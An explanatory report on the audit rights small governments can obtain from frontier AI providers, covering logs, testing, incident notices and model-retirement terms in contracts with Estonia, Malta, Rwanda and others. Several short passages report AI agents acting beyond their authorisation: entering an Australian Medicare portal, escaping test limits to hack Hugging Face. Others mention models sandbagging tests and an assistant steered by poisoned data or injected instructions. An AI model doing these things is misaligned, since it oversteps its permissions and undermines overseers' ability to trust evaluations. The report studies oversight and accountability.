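# Audit Rights Small Governments Can Obtain from Frontier AI Providers

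## Small governments as customers, and the four kinds of access they ask for

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a few companies build them. A government that wants to use one in its schools, clinics or offices usually buys access from a frontier model provider, which is a company that develops these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Teachers or nurses send text over the internet and read the model's replies, while the model stays on computers that the provider or a cloud company runs.

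Suppose the education ministry of a country with 1.5 million people has put a tutoring chatbot, built on a foreign model, into every upper secondary school, much as Estonia did in the programme that Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes. A parent complains that in March the tutor gave a sixteen-year-old dangerous advice about dieting. The ministry needs logs to see what the tutor wrote. To learn how often it writes such things, the ministry has to test the model or see someone else's tests. If the provider already knew of the fault, it should have sent the ministry an incident report, and if it has changed the model since March, it should have given notice beforehand. Without an audit right, the ministry can only request this information. An audit right is an enforceable entitlement to obtain such information from a provider, or to inspect it, in order to check a claim.

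### Who counts as a small government

A small government is a national government whose AI spending is negligible to the provider. It usually governs fewer than about ten million people or a small economy, but spending is the most important criterion because a provider has little commercial reason to rewrite its terms for a customer that brings in so little revenue. Apolitical puts the budget for Estonia's pilot year at €4 million, half of it from private partners. Such customers are now common. OpenAI (2026) names Estonia, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago in the first group of its Education for Countries programme, which Singapore joined in May. Rwanda has more than ten million people but counts as small because of the size of its economy.

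The terms that larger states obtain are a useful upper bound on what small ones can get. Australia has some 28 million people, an AI Safety Institute and a prime minister who meets Anthropic's chief executive in person. If Australia cannot get a provider to promise incident reports, a country with a twentieth of its population probably cannot either. The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April provides for technical exchanges with safety institutions but has no clause on logs, incident reports or changes to models. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic refused such clauses. In the ministers' briefing for the same day, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Australian Government, 2026), the first item under "What we want" was Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia.

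Such a limit is only a presumption, because a small state can occasionally get better terms than a large one. A provider gives up little by making a concession to a country with few users, and it may want the publicity of a national launch.

### Four supply routes

How a government comes by a model largely settles whom it can hold to account.

Under a direct contract, the government and the provider owe each other the duties the contract contains. Public bodies in small states also sign such contracts. The University of Tartu's *ChatGPT Education* says that the Estonian university's agreement with OpenAI lasts one year, to 5 December 2026. Ordering through a reseller does not necessarily change the parties. Carahsoft, which sells software to American public bodies, has on its website a services agreement between the customer and OpenAI. A directly negotiated clause may still be overridden,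 because OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, prevail wherever they conflict with the customer's own agreement. A ministry that has negotiated a clause on logs therefore needs a lawyer to check that the clause still applies.

When a government uses a model through a cloud platform, the developer and the cloud company split the provider's duties. Anthropic's model, Claude, is available this way through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer using either platform acknowledges that Anthropic "is not responsible for Cloud Platforms" and that changes to those platforms may materially affect its use of the model. A customer that uses a model from a company other than Amazon on Bedrock also accepts the extra terms for that model that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sets out in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

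The records may then be held by a company that did not build the model. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting in which AWS may keep inputs and outputs for its own staff to review and shares none of that content with the model's developer. Some developers require this review before they allow access to their models. AWS may also store or review content outside that setting in limited circumstances, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The ministry with the dieting complaint might therefore have to ask Amazon for any surviving copy of the conversation and Anthropic for an explanation of the model's behaviour.

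When licences are donated or subsidised, the state may not be the user. *OpenAI seals deal in Malta to give all Maltese access to ChatGPT* (Aaj TV, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the Maltese government agreed to give every resident a year of ChatGPT Plus after a free course on using AI. ChatGPT Plus is a personal subscription, so OpenAI's ordinary duties are to the resident, and what the Maltese state can demand depends on its own agreement with the company. Governments with strong bargaining positions also receive subsidies. *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes an offer to American federal, state, local and tribal governments of half-price usage and free licences that normally cost $15 per user per month. A free licence can carry the same duties as a paid one, but its holder has no licence fee to withhold if the provider fails to meet them.

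The last is the memorandum of understanding (MoU), a signed statement of intent between a government and a company, usually without legal force. Australia's MoU with Anthropic "is not intended to have legal effect". The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, is "voluntary, not legally binding".

A government that signs an MoU often has another kind of access as well. In February 2026, Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda that covers health, education and the public sector. *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?* (Sofi, 2026) points out that government developers are also training on Anthropic's programming tool. They pay with credits from Anthropic for its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives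 answers. Health officials are designing their work around Anthropic's model. Sofi asks who is accountable if Anthropic retires the model, changes its prices or handles data differently. The memorandum alone makes nobody accountable. API customers do accept Anthropic's commercial terms, so a contract exists, but it may give the Rwandan state no better rights than any small firm with an account.

### Logs, evaluations, incident reports and notices of change

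The four kinds of access cover different matters, so a ministry that has one can still know nothing about what the others would show.

| Kind of access | What the ministry gets | A question it can answer | A question it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Records of what users sent to a model, what it returned, what it did and who used it | What did the tutor write to this pupil on 12 March? | Why did the model write that? |
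| Evaluation access | The ability to test a model, or to see the results of the provider's own tests | How often does the model get a drug dose wrong in the national language? | Did a nurse act on a wrong dose last month? |
| Incident report | Notice from a provider that its system failed, suffered a breach or caused harm | Did last week's breach expose our clinics' records? | Which failures has the provider missed or kept to itself? |
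| Model-change notice | Advance warning that a provider will alter, replace or withdraw a model | On what date will the version we tested stop running? | Will the new version treat our pupils any worse? |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical investigation that shows why logs matter. A financial firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs, the instructions it gave the assistant and the documents the assistant could consult. From these it can work out whether someone tampered with a document or hid instructions in a text. It cannot inspect the model itself, but the model's provider can, and can also test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator who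 sees only the harmful outputs has to draw conclusions from experiments on substitute models, with much lower confidence. Without logs, a ministry would be in the regulator's position rather than the firm's, even though it is a customer.

A right to see logs is of little use without a duty to retain them. Much of the evidence closest to an incident, such as the exact text assembled for the model when it answered, exists only briefly and companies rarely keep it, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note. The buyer's own law may also restrict access to logs. Estonia, for example, treats pupils' chats as private correspondence that teachers may not read without consent, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

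Evaluations and change notices depend on each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Silent updates also hinder investigations, according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, because nobody outside the provider can then reliably reproduce what the model did before. A ministry that tested its tutor in January and gets no change notices cannot tell whether its results still hold in June.

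Incident reports are the broadest kind of access, because a government may need one about a system it never bought. The Maltese newspaper Illum reported in *Aġent tal-OpenAI jidħol mingħajr awtorizzazzjoni f'portal tal-Medicare Awstraljan* that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, entered an Australian government Medicare portal without authorisation. A clause limited to the service a customer bought would not cover a case like that.

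### Right, power and voluntary access

Each kind of access can rest on one of three foundations. A contractual right binds the provider because it signed the contract, and the customer can enforce that right, but only while the contract runs and only within its wording. Large buyers build such duties into purchasing. The UK Department for Work and Pensions stated in a written answer of 2 November (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026) that suppliers must provide "relevant AI and security evidence" during procurement and that security assurance continues for the life of the contract. The answer does not specify what counts as relevant, or whether any of the evidence concerns the model's behaviour as well as its security.

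A regulator's legal power comes from statute, so it requires neither a purchase nor the provider's consent, and it can cover systems that the government does not use. An example is Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite for regulatory reporting of incidents. To use such a power, a government needs capable staff and a provider with something to lose in its territory, and a small state outside a bloc like the EU may have neither.

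Voluntary access is information or testing that a provider grants without any enforceable duty to do so and may withdraw. It can still be valuable. Brundage and colleagues record that British and American government testers have found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. But developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. The passage on technical exchange in DSIT's memorandum with OpenAI provides only that the work "may include" a new information-sharing programme.

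In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The incident raised the question of how far Britain can rely on AI providers' goodwill. In a letter to the AI minister on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments remained sufficient. Britain has one of the best-known government AI testing bodies in the world, and a senior parliamentarian there still had to ask, so a smaller state should not assume that it will be told about such incidents.

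### A ladder of depth

Access also varies in how much the buyer has to take on trust. Published documents, such as the reports that providers issue with new models, require the most trust. Anyone can read them, but the provider decides what goes in. A confidential report by an independent auditor, such as a SOC 2 report on a company's security controls, requires less trust because an outsider has checked something. But the buyer did not choose the questions, and good security controls don't show whether a tutor gives sound advice.

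The next kind of access lets the buyer run its own tests. These are usually black-box tests, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor should have at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. The paper's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice is now too strong. The guarantee fails once the provider changes the model, and Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems may strategically underperform in tests.

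The most extensive kind of access is on-site inspection, where auditors can question staff, read internal records and examine the model itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes white-box access, which covers the model's internal numbers and the ability to retrain it, from "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company developed and deployed the model. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, but a contract that uses the term should define it because its meaning varies. In the 2024 paper it means a partial view of the model's inner workings, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean logs and other deployment records, with no view of the inner workings.

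Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier companies. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A small government that demanded a full inspection would be asking for more than the best-equipped auditors can yet deliver.

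A higher rung is not always more useful. For the ministry with the dieting complaint, two hundred test conversations in the national language would probably be more useful than a tour of the provider's offices.

### Secret contracts

Most signed contracts between governments and providers are secret, which limits what anyone can conclude about them. On 3 November 2026, Malta's economy minister, Silvio Schembri, declined to lay the OpenAI agreement before parliament because it contained confidential and commercially sensitive information. He offered to show it privately to Darren Carabott, the opposition member who had asked for it, on condition that Carabott keep it confidential. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reported that about 32,000 people had by then completed the course attached to the deal, and that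 the minister's answer gave no details of the deal's value, its commercial conditions or the parties' specific obligations. The public therefore cannot tell whether the agreement includes a generous right to incident reports or none at all.

The same holds for the specialists who test models before release. Developers grant them access through individual contracts whose terms are "rarely visible to the public", in the words of Brundage and colleagues. Governments readily publish memoranda, which are not binding, but tend to keep binding contracts private, so the public documents probably make small states look weaker than they are. A published contract with an audit clause proves that a government obtained one. Showing that a provider refused requires a record of the refusal, because a published contract may lack the clause when the government never asked for it or when it sits in an unpublished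 annex.

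## What standard contracts give any customer

Negotiated contracts are mostly secret, but the standard ones are public and show the minimum a government gets when it signs up like any other customer. A ministry that buys this way accepts a main agreement, rules for particular products and a data processing addendum (DPA), which governs how the provider handles the customer's data. Almost everything resembling an audit right is in the DPA. Companies write DPAs to satisfy privacy law, so the rights in them concern personal data and hardly ever the model.

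### Which versions are in force

OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that records changes to companies' terms. It replaced a May 2025 version that is still easy to find as a PDF. ConductAtlas detected changes to five sentences on 13 June, but its August copy still had the January date at the top. Because the text may change without a new date, a ministry should save a copy of the agreement on the day it accepts it.

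OpenAI has a separate version of its standard agreement for American federal agencies, which the US General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026. A clause that appears both there and in the May 2025 version is very likely in the current standard agreement too. Under the federal version, terms a customer writes into its own purchase order have no effect, and the order form outranks every other document. Since OpenAI's service terms otherwise override the customer's agreement, the order form is probably the safest place for a negotiated promise about logs or testing.

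Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to change most terms 30 days after posting the new ones. The company may amend its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) only as far as new data protection law requires, and the addendum prevails over the main terms in a conflict. A ministry's audit and breach-notice rights are therefore probably more durable than the rest of its standard contract with Anthropic.

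### Audits of data handling

OpenAI's DPA, updated on 1 December 2025, lets a customer audit or inspect the company once a year at the customer's expense (OpenAI, 2025). The audit must be "necessary to confirm that OpenAI is processing Customer Data" as the DPA requires, and "Customer Data" covers only personal data that OpenAI processes for the customer. The customer must first have a confidentiality agreement in place. Where data protection law permits, OpenAI may instead provide a summary of its outside auditors' reports.

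An education ministry could still use such an audit to check who at OpenAI can read pupils' chats, or whether the company uses the chats for anything other than providing the service.

But the right exists only "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies that process personal data for a customer to allow audits, so an Estonian ministry can rely on the clause. A government whose own law has no such rule may have no right to inspect anything. Because the right depends more on a country's laws than on its size, a small state that cannot renegotiate the contract might still expand its rights under it by passing a law that requires data processors to accept audits. OpenAI could still dispute whether the new law applied to its processing.

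Anthropic's audit clause doesn't depend on local law. The customer, or an outside auditor it appoints, may audit Anthropic's "applicable controls" and its compliance with the DPA. The two sides must agree on reasonable details, including the start date, scope and duration, which gives Anthropic considerable influence over what the auditor sees. The customer may usually audit only once in twelve months, but this limit doesn't apply if there are signs of non-compliance or a data protection regulator demands an audit. The customer pays Anthropic's reasonable costs unless data protection law requires the audit or a security breach prompted it. It may use the results only to meet its regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic complies with the DPA, so a ministry could not use them to compare Anthropic with its rivals in the next tender.

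Neither company's clause covers how a model behaves, what data went into its training or how it performed in safety tests. The closest provision is in an annex to Anthropic's DPA, which describes procedures "designed to test, approve, and monitor all changes" to technology that processes customer data. A lawyer could argue that a model is such technology, so an auditor may check whether Anthropic tested a new version before releasing it. The argument would probably fail, because the whole annex is about information security. Even if it succeeded, the auditor might learn that a testing procedure existed but not what the tests found.

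Copies of other auditors' reports are much easier to get. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to supply its most recent reports once a year on written request. Anthropic offers its SOC 2 report and a summary of its latest penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into its systems. A ministry's security team can use these documents, but they offer little to anyone worried about the advice an AI tutor gives.

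OpenAI's DPA for American federal buyers has the same audit clause as the standard one, although their main agreement gives them better terms on suspension, arbitration and several other matters. Outsiders can't tell whether these buyers asked for stronger audit rights.

The contracts' wider duties to provide information fall on the customer. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with its reasonable requests for information about their identity and their use of the service. Federal agencies that use OpenAI's accredited government API must notify OpenAI if they detect notable spikes in severe abuse.

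### Incident notices for breaches of personal data

Anthropic promises to notify customers of a security breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it. Under its standard DPA, OpenAI must notify customers only "without undue delay", so a customer that heard late would have to argue that the delay was undue. Federal agencies obtained a 72-hour limit from OpenAI. A small firm with an Anthropic account therefore has a shorter deadline than federal agencies have from OpenAI, which suggests that these deadlines depend as much on how a company usually drafts its contracts as on the customer's bargaining power.

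Anthropic's notice should also be more informative than OpenAI's. Where reasonably possible, Anthropic must state roughly how many people and records are affected, the likely consequences and what it is doing in response. OpenAI must give "reasonable assistance" with the customer's legal duties.

Both contracts define a breach as a security failure that exposes, alters or destroys the customer's own personal data. OpenAI's definition explicitly includes data held by its subcontractors, whereas Anthropic's refers to a breach of "Anthropic's security". Neither definition covers harmful output. If an AI tutor gives a sixteen-year-old dangerous dieting advice, no data has been stolen or lost, so neither company has to report it, even if its staff already knew that the model tended to give such advice. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would not have triggered OpenAI's clause either,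 unless OpenAI was processing the portal's records for Australia as a customer. A ministry on standard terms can therefore expect notice within days if its chat records are stolen, but the company may never tell it about a known fault in the model.

### Retirement and silent change

Providers give notice mainly of retirement, when they switch a model off and software that depends on it stops working. Silent changes are a greater threat to a ministry that relies on earlier tests. In a silent change, the provider alters the model or the software around it but keeps the same name. This is harder to notice because the answers change but nothing breaks.

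For models on its API, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice of retirement if the model is generally available and three months if it is a specialised variant. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. All these periods can shrink if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The minimum in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is 60 days for publicly released models. The notice that customers have received varies considerably:

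| Model | Service | Announced | Last day or shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Anthropic API | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | Six months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Anthropic API | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 days |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Six months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | OpenAI API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Three months |
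| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic API | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

Anthropic now normally gives only its minimum notice before retiring a model. Every retirement date it has announced since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days after the notice. That is very little time for a health ministry that has to test the replacement in its own language and have clinicians read the answers.

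OpenAI is giving API customers three months' notice of the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though neither model resembles its examples of specialised variants and OpenAI cites no safety reason in its list of retirements. One customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum of a shutdown "without required notice".

The API notice periods do not cover the ChatGPT application. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April, but only in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have tailored to a task. A school system that buys ChatGPT accounts should expect less warning than one that builds a tutor on the API.

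Both companies publish these periods in their technical documentation. Anthropic's commercial terms do not require it to give notice of a model change, and they allow it to end the whole contract on 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises before retiring a model.

OpenAI has a narrow contractual duty to email customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave and must give thirty days' notice. ConductAtlas found the five-day limit still in the agreement in August 2026. OpenAI makes the initial judgement about whether an update is that serious, and few ministries could test a model, take legal advice and get a minister's approval within a week. Federal agencies have a far better clause, under which no material reduction in services takes effect without the government's express consent. OpenAI can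 evidently work with such a clause, at least for its home government.

The same model can have different retirement dates depending on who sells it, so a ministry that buys through a cloud company has to watch the seller's list as well as the developer's. Anthropic's dates apply on Microsoft Foundry and to the version of Claude that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud. Google sets its own dates for the version it manages, as Amazon does for Bedrock. Anthropic emails retirement notices to customers who use its API directly, but advises those on any cloud platform not to rely on an email. Microsoft warns in its retirement list for OpenAI models on Azure that some models are retired without a deprecation period, the stage at which it closes a model to new customers.

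A customer's main protection against unannounced model changes is a pinned version, a model name that always refers to the same model. On OpenAI's API, such names usually include a date, as in "gpt-5-2025-08-07", while a name without a date may later point to a newer model. One thread on OpenAI's forum concerned a "regression in non-English production voice agents" and compared an undated model name with a dated one. A forum complaint is weak evidence, but a country whose language has few speakers has particular reason to check for such differences. Anthropic's recent model names, such as "claude-opus-5-5", have no date. A ministry that uses them should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the model behind the name will stay the same.

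Even when a customer pins a model version, the settings and tools around it can change. OpenAI has told users that it will keep adjusting the ChatGPT setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic has removed temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, from the API version dated 21 October 2026. Testers often set temperature low so that repeated questions get similar answers. A ministry that repeated its spring tests without this setting might get more varied results even from the same model, and would need statistical tests to separate a real change from chance. OpenAI also gave customers almost six months' notice that its hosted evaluation tools would close on 30 November 2026, and advised them to move their tests to another product, Promptfoo.

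### What a customer can log

A government that builds its own software on an API can keep complete logs of questions and answers, because they all pass through its system. It needs no one's permission, but it has to set this up before anything goes wrong.

The provider of a chat application holds the records, and what a customer can export depends on its plan. OpenAI offers Enterprise and Edu customers a Compliance Platform that exports logs and metadata from their ChatGPT workspace. In December 2025, OpenAI added records of logins, administrators' actions and the use of Codex, its programming tool. It also began to supply the logs as files that cannot be changed afterwards, which matters to a ministry that may have to produce them as evidence. The personal subscriptions that Malta's residents receive give the state no workspace to export records from.

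Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may also be able to read, share and remove users' content. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for obtaining users' consent. In Estonian schools, getting that consent is likely to be harder than the technical work.

Anthropic lets API customers download a file that breaks down their usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies each piece of software. The file shows a ministry which models its systems have used, but not what the models wrote.

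Other records stay with the provider. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, programs that automatically flag suspected misuse. For the ministry with the dieting complaint, a classifier output might be the most interesting record, because it could show whether OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversation. But OpenAI creates these logs to enforce its own policies, and its standard DPA gives the customer no specific right to a copy. If a parent complains in May about a conversation in March, OpenAI will normally have deleted the logs already.

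A ministry should export its logs before it ends its contract. Both companies generally delete a former customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, although Anthropic will return a copy if the customer asks within that period. Both may keep some content to deal with misuse.

### Restrictions on testing and publication

The standard terms don't stop a ministry from asking a model thousands of ordinary medical questions and marking the answers. The risk begins when the ministry tests the model as an attacker would. Safety researchers call this red-teaming, and it often involves jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules.

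OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", get around rate limits or reverse engineer the service. The federal version has the same list, which makes no exception for safety research. Anthropic's equivalent clause is shorter and does not mention safeguards, but it bars reverse engineering and helping anyone else do it. That could matter to a ministry that pays a university to probe a model. Customers must also follow Anthropic's separate usage policy.

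A company might well tolerate a public body's red-teaming. A ministry should still get written permission, because the standard terms let either company suspend a customer that breaks these restrictions. Such a customer also loses a protection in OpenAI's agreement, which normally shields each side from claims for indirect losses.

A ministry has more freedom to publish its own test results than anything it learns from the provider. Both companies assign a model's outputs to the customer, so a ministry can generally publish the answers it received. However, OpenAI's agreement forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission, so an official report on "our contract with OpenAI" might breach it. Anthropic's terms contain no such ban, and they allow Anthropic to name the customer publicly unless the customer opts out.

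Audit reports and inspection results are OpenAI's confidential information. A ministry may share them with staff, contractors and agents who need them, all of whom must accept the same confidentiality terms. Another government would not normally qualify, which makes it hard for two small states to share the cost of one audit. The contracts permit disclosure that the law requires, so a freedom of information act or a parliamentary committee's legal powers might compel disclosure of a report that the minister could not release voluntarily. The ministry would still have to notify the provider, and American agencies must give OpenAI a chance to object before they release its information.

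### Suspension, damages and disputes

Both providers may suspend service when the law requires it. The clauses also cover the laws of countries other than the customer's, so an American order can cut off a foreign ministry that has done nothing wrong. The US export order of June 2026 showed that this is a real risk. Anthropic may end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes that serving the customer is illegal. It may also suspend service if continuing would materially raise its costs, or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and accepts no liability for the consequences.

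American agencies' version of the contract gives them some protection from suspension. OpenAI may still suspend service when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency. But if OpenAI alleges a breach of contract, it has to use the government's disputes procedure and keep providing the service in the meantime. A small government on standard terms has no such protection, so it has reason to be cautious about aggressively testing a model that its clinics use every day.

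If a provider breaks its promises, the customer can recover little. Both companies generally limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses. For a government with donated licences, that sum may be close to zero. OpenAI's limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, while Anthropic's only exceptions are each side's promises to defend the other against third-party claims. Local law may override some of these limits. In the federal version, OpenAI expressly accepts that the limit does not apply to death or injury caused by its negligence, and a health ministry has good reason to ask for the same wording.

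A customer usually has to enforce its rights through arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court. Anthropic's arbitrations take place in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and in San Francisco for everyone else. A Rwandan ministry on these terms would have to bring its case in California, in English, and could win at most a year's fees in damages. But Anthropic's terms also let either side seek equitable relief, which includes a court order to do what the contract requires and would be more useful than damages to a ministry that wants an audit.

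### A complaint about medical advice

Suppose a health ministry has used a provider's API to build an assistant for nurses in rural clinics. In September, nurses complain that since the summer the assistant has become vaguer about when a baby with a fever needs to go to hospital.

The ministry needs the answers from July, which it has only if its own software stored them. It then has to find out which model produced each answer. This should be recorded in its own logs, and Anthropic's usage file would help confirm it.

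The next step is to put July's questions to both the old and new models. No clause forbids this, but the old model must still be running. On 5 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and it switched the model off on 5 August, so a ministry that had been using it could not make the comparison on Anthropic's API in September. OpenAI may sometimes provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date and directs interested customers to its sales team, but few small health ministries are likely to have the budget for this.

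If the tests confirm the decline, the ministry will want to know what the provider changed. OpenAI must notify customers of a material reduction in functionality, but it could reply that the service functions as it did before. Its service terms also exclude diagnosing and treating patients from the intended uses, which undermines any claim that good medical advice was part of the agreement. The ministry's best argument is OpenAI's warranty that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. The warranty would help if OpenAI had published a specific description of how well the model handles such questions, although the same agreement rules out any guarantee that the content is accurate. Anthropic gives no comparable warranty and makes customers responsible for judging whether the outputs suit their purposes.

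An audit request would fail with either provider because the complaint is not about personal data. For the same reason, neither company would have had to send an incident notice, even if a child had come to harm.

The ministry can end its contract with Anthropic at any time by giving notice. It can leave OpenAI mid-term only if OpenAI has sent a notice of reduced functionality within the past five business days, or if the ministry can prove a material breach that OpenAI failed to fix within thirty days. OpenAI does not normally refund fees.

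Publishing the answers may put more pressure on the provider than any of these clauses. The ministry can print the July and September answers side by side after removing anything that identifies a patient. If the model is OpenAI's, a lawyer should first check what the accompanying press release reveals about the contract.

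## What agreements between small states and providers contain

A government that negotiates its own agreement may get better terms than the standard ones. No publicly available agreement text entitles a small state to chat logs, incident reports or notice of model changes, but most of the agreements are private, and some may include such clauses.

The table uses three scores. A kind of access is "promised" if a public text or an official statement offers it, "absent" if the full text is public and lacks it, and "unknown" if the text is private. No country is scored "refused", which would require a record of a provider turning down a request.

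| Country and provider | What is public | Logs | Evaluations | Incident reports | Model-change notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia: OpenAI, Google | Officials' statements about the contracts | Foundation has usage statistics; access to chats unknown | Joint research on learning promised by OpenAI; safety tests unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rwanda: Anthropic | Announcement of the MoU | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
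| Singapore: OpenAI | Ministry's summary of the MoU | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Malta: OpenAI | Minister's refusal to publish | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Greece: OpenAI | Description of OpenAI's education programme | Unknown | Joint research on learning promised; safety tests unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australia: Anthropic | Full MoU | Absent | Technical exchanges in the MoU; joint evaluations promised only in Anthropic's announcement | Absent | Absent |
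| United Kingdom: OpenAI | Full MoU | Absent | Information sharing mentioned as a possibility | Absent | Absent |

Iceland and Luxembourg should also count as unknown until somebody produces a text.

### Estonia

Estonia has the fullest public record of the small states. When it announced its AI Leap schools programme in February 2025, it had begun negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025). It eventually made deals with OpenAI and Google. In The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap*, Riin Saadjärv, the ministry's head of education technology, says Estonia had wanted a European chatbot and opened talks with the French company Mistral, but Mistral's product was not ready.

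OpenAI and Google both had to sign data management agreements that bar them from training their models on pupils' data and require them to store the programme's data in agreed data centres. Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation that runs AI Leap, told GovInsider that the data stay in Europe. It is hard to tell how much Estonia gained by negotiating, because OpenAI (2025) was already advertising ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, as compliant with the GDPR. Estonia would also struggle to check these promises. A ministry cannot tell from a chatbot's answers whether its pupils' conversations were used for training, so it would need an audit of OpenAI's data handling.

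The contract that might provide for such an audit is private. On 23 September 2025, Margit Sutrop, a member of Estonia's parliament, asked whether schools or legislators could find out what the foundation had agreed with OpenAI, according to committee minutes (Riigikogu, 2025). Kristel Niidas, an official at the justice ministry, confirmed that a contract existed but said it was not public because the foundation is a private-law body. The state pays half of the foundation's costs. Estonia created it to bring in business partners, and one result is that parents and schools cannot simply look up the terms.

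This matters to the schools because, as an education ministry lawyer told the committee, each school is the data controller, the body legally responsible for personal data under the GDPR. The school contracts with the foundation, which contracts with OpenAI, so a head teacher who wanted to know what OpenAI did with a pupil's chat would have to ask through the foundation. By May 2026, 130 schools had signed up for the pupils' ChatGPT app, according to the foundation's slides (TI-Hüpe, 2026).

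#### Whether researchers receive the logs

Estonia's difficulties with logs seem to come at least as much from its own institutions as from OpenAI. The minutes of an Estonian Academy of Sciences committee meeting on 3 October 2025 describe collecting, storing and analysing the programme's data in Estonia as very important, but how to do so as unresolved (Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia, 2025). The national data protection authority opposed storing the data with third parties such as Estonia's shared scientific computing service. The foundation had little capacity, and collecting data was not its first priority. The committee feared that deletion of the data would begin before anyone had saved a copy.

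The researchers needed the chat logs to look for changes in pupils' motivation and in how they reflect on their own learning. Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu told the same meeting that the ideal study would randomly assign schools to use the app or go without it, but that political and ethical objections ruled this out. He proposed instead to follow pupils' results over the school year and, in parallel, to use machine learning to analyse their chats.

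OpenAI does not object to such sharing in principle. Stanford University (2025) announced that July that OpenAI had agreed to give Stanford education researchers data from real classrooms. But Henrik Trasberg, then a legal adviser at the justice ministry, warned the Riigikogu committee that contracts and the limits of the companies' platforms might block research on the data in practice, even if the research was lawful.

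Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI have since begun a joint study of more than 9,000 pupils. It is not publicly known whether the Estonian researchers can read any of the chats. GovInsider reported that the ethics of using the chats for research were still under debate in spring 2026.

Estonian law also limits what a school can do with logs. The amendment officials presented to the committee set a maximum period for keeping the data, whereas an investigator would want a minimum. A ministry lawyer said that school psychologists would not normally need access, because their work is not teaching. If a pupil received dangerous dieting advice, the psychologist might therefore be unable to see it unless the pupil chose to share it.

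The foundation does have usage statistics, and even these are useful. OpenAI says ChatGPT Edu reaches over 20,000 students in Estonia. According to the foundation's own figures for May 2026, 19,674 pupils had received an invitation, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 used the app that month. Without these figures, the ministry might have believed the app had more than three times as many regular users as it did.

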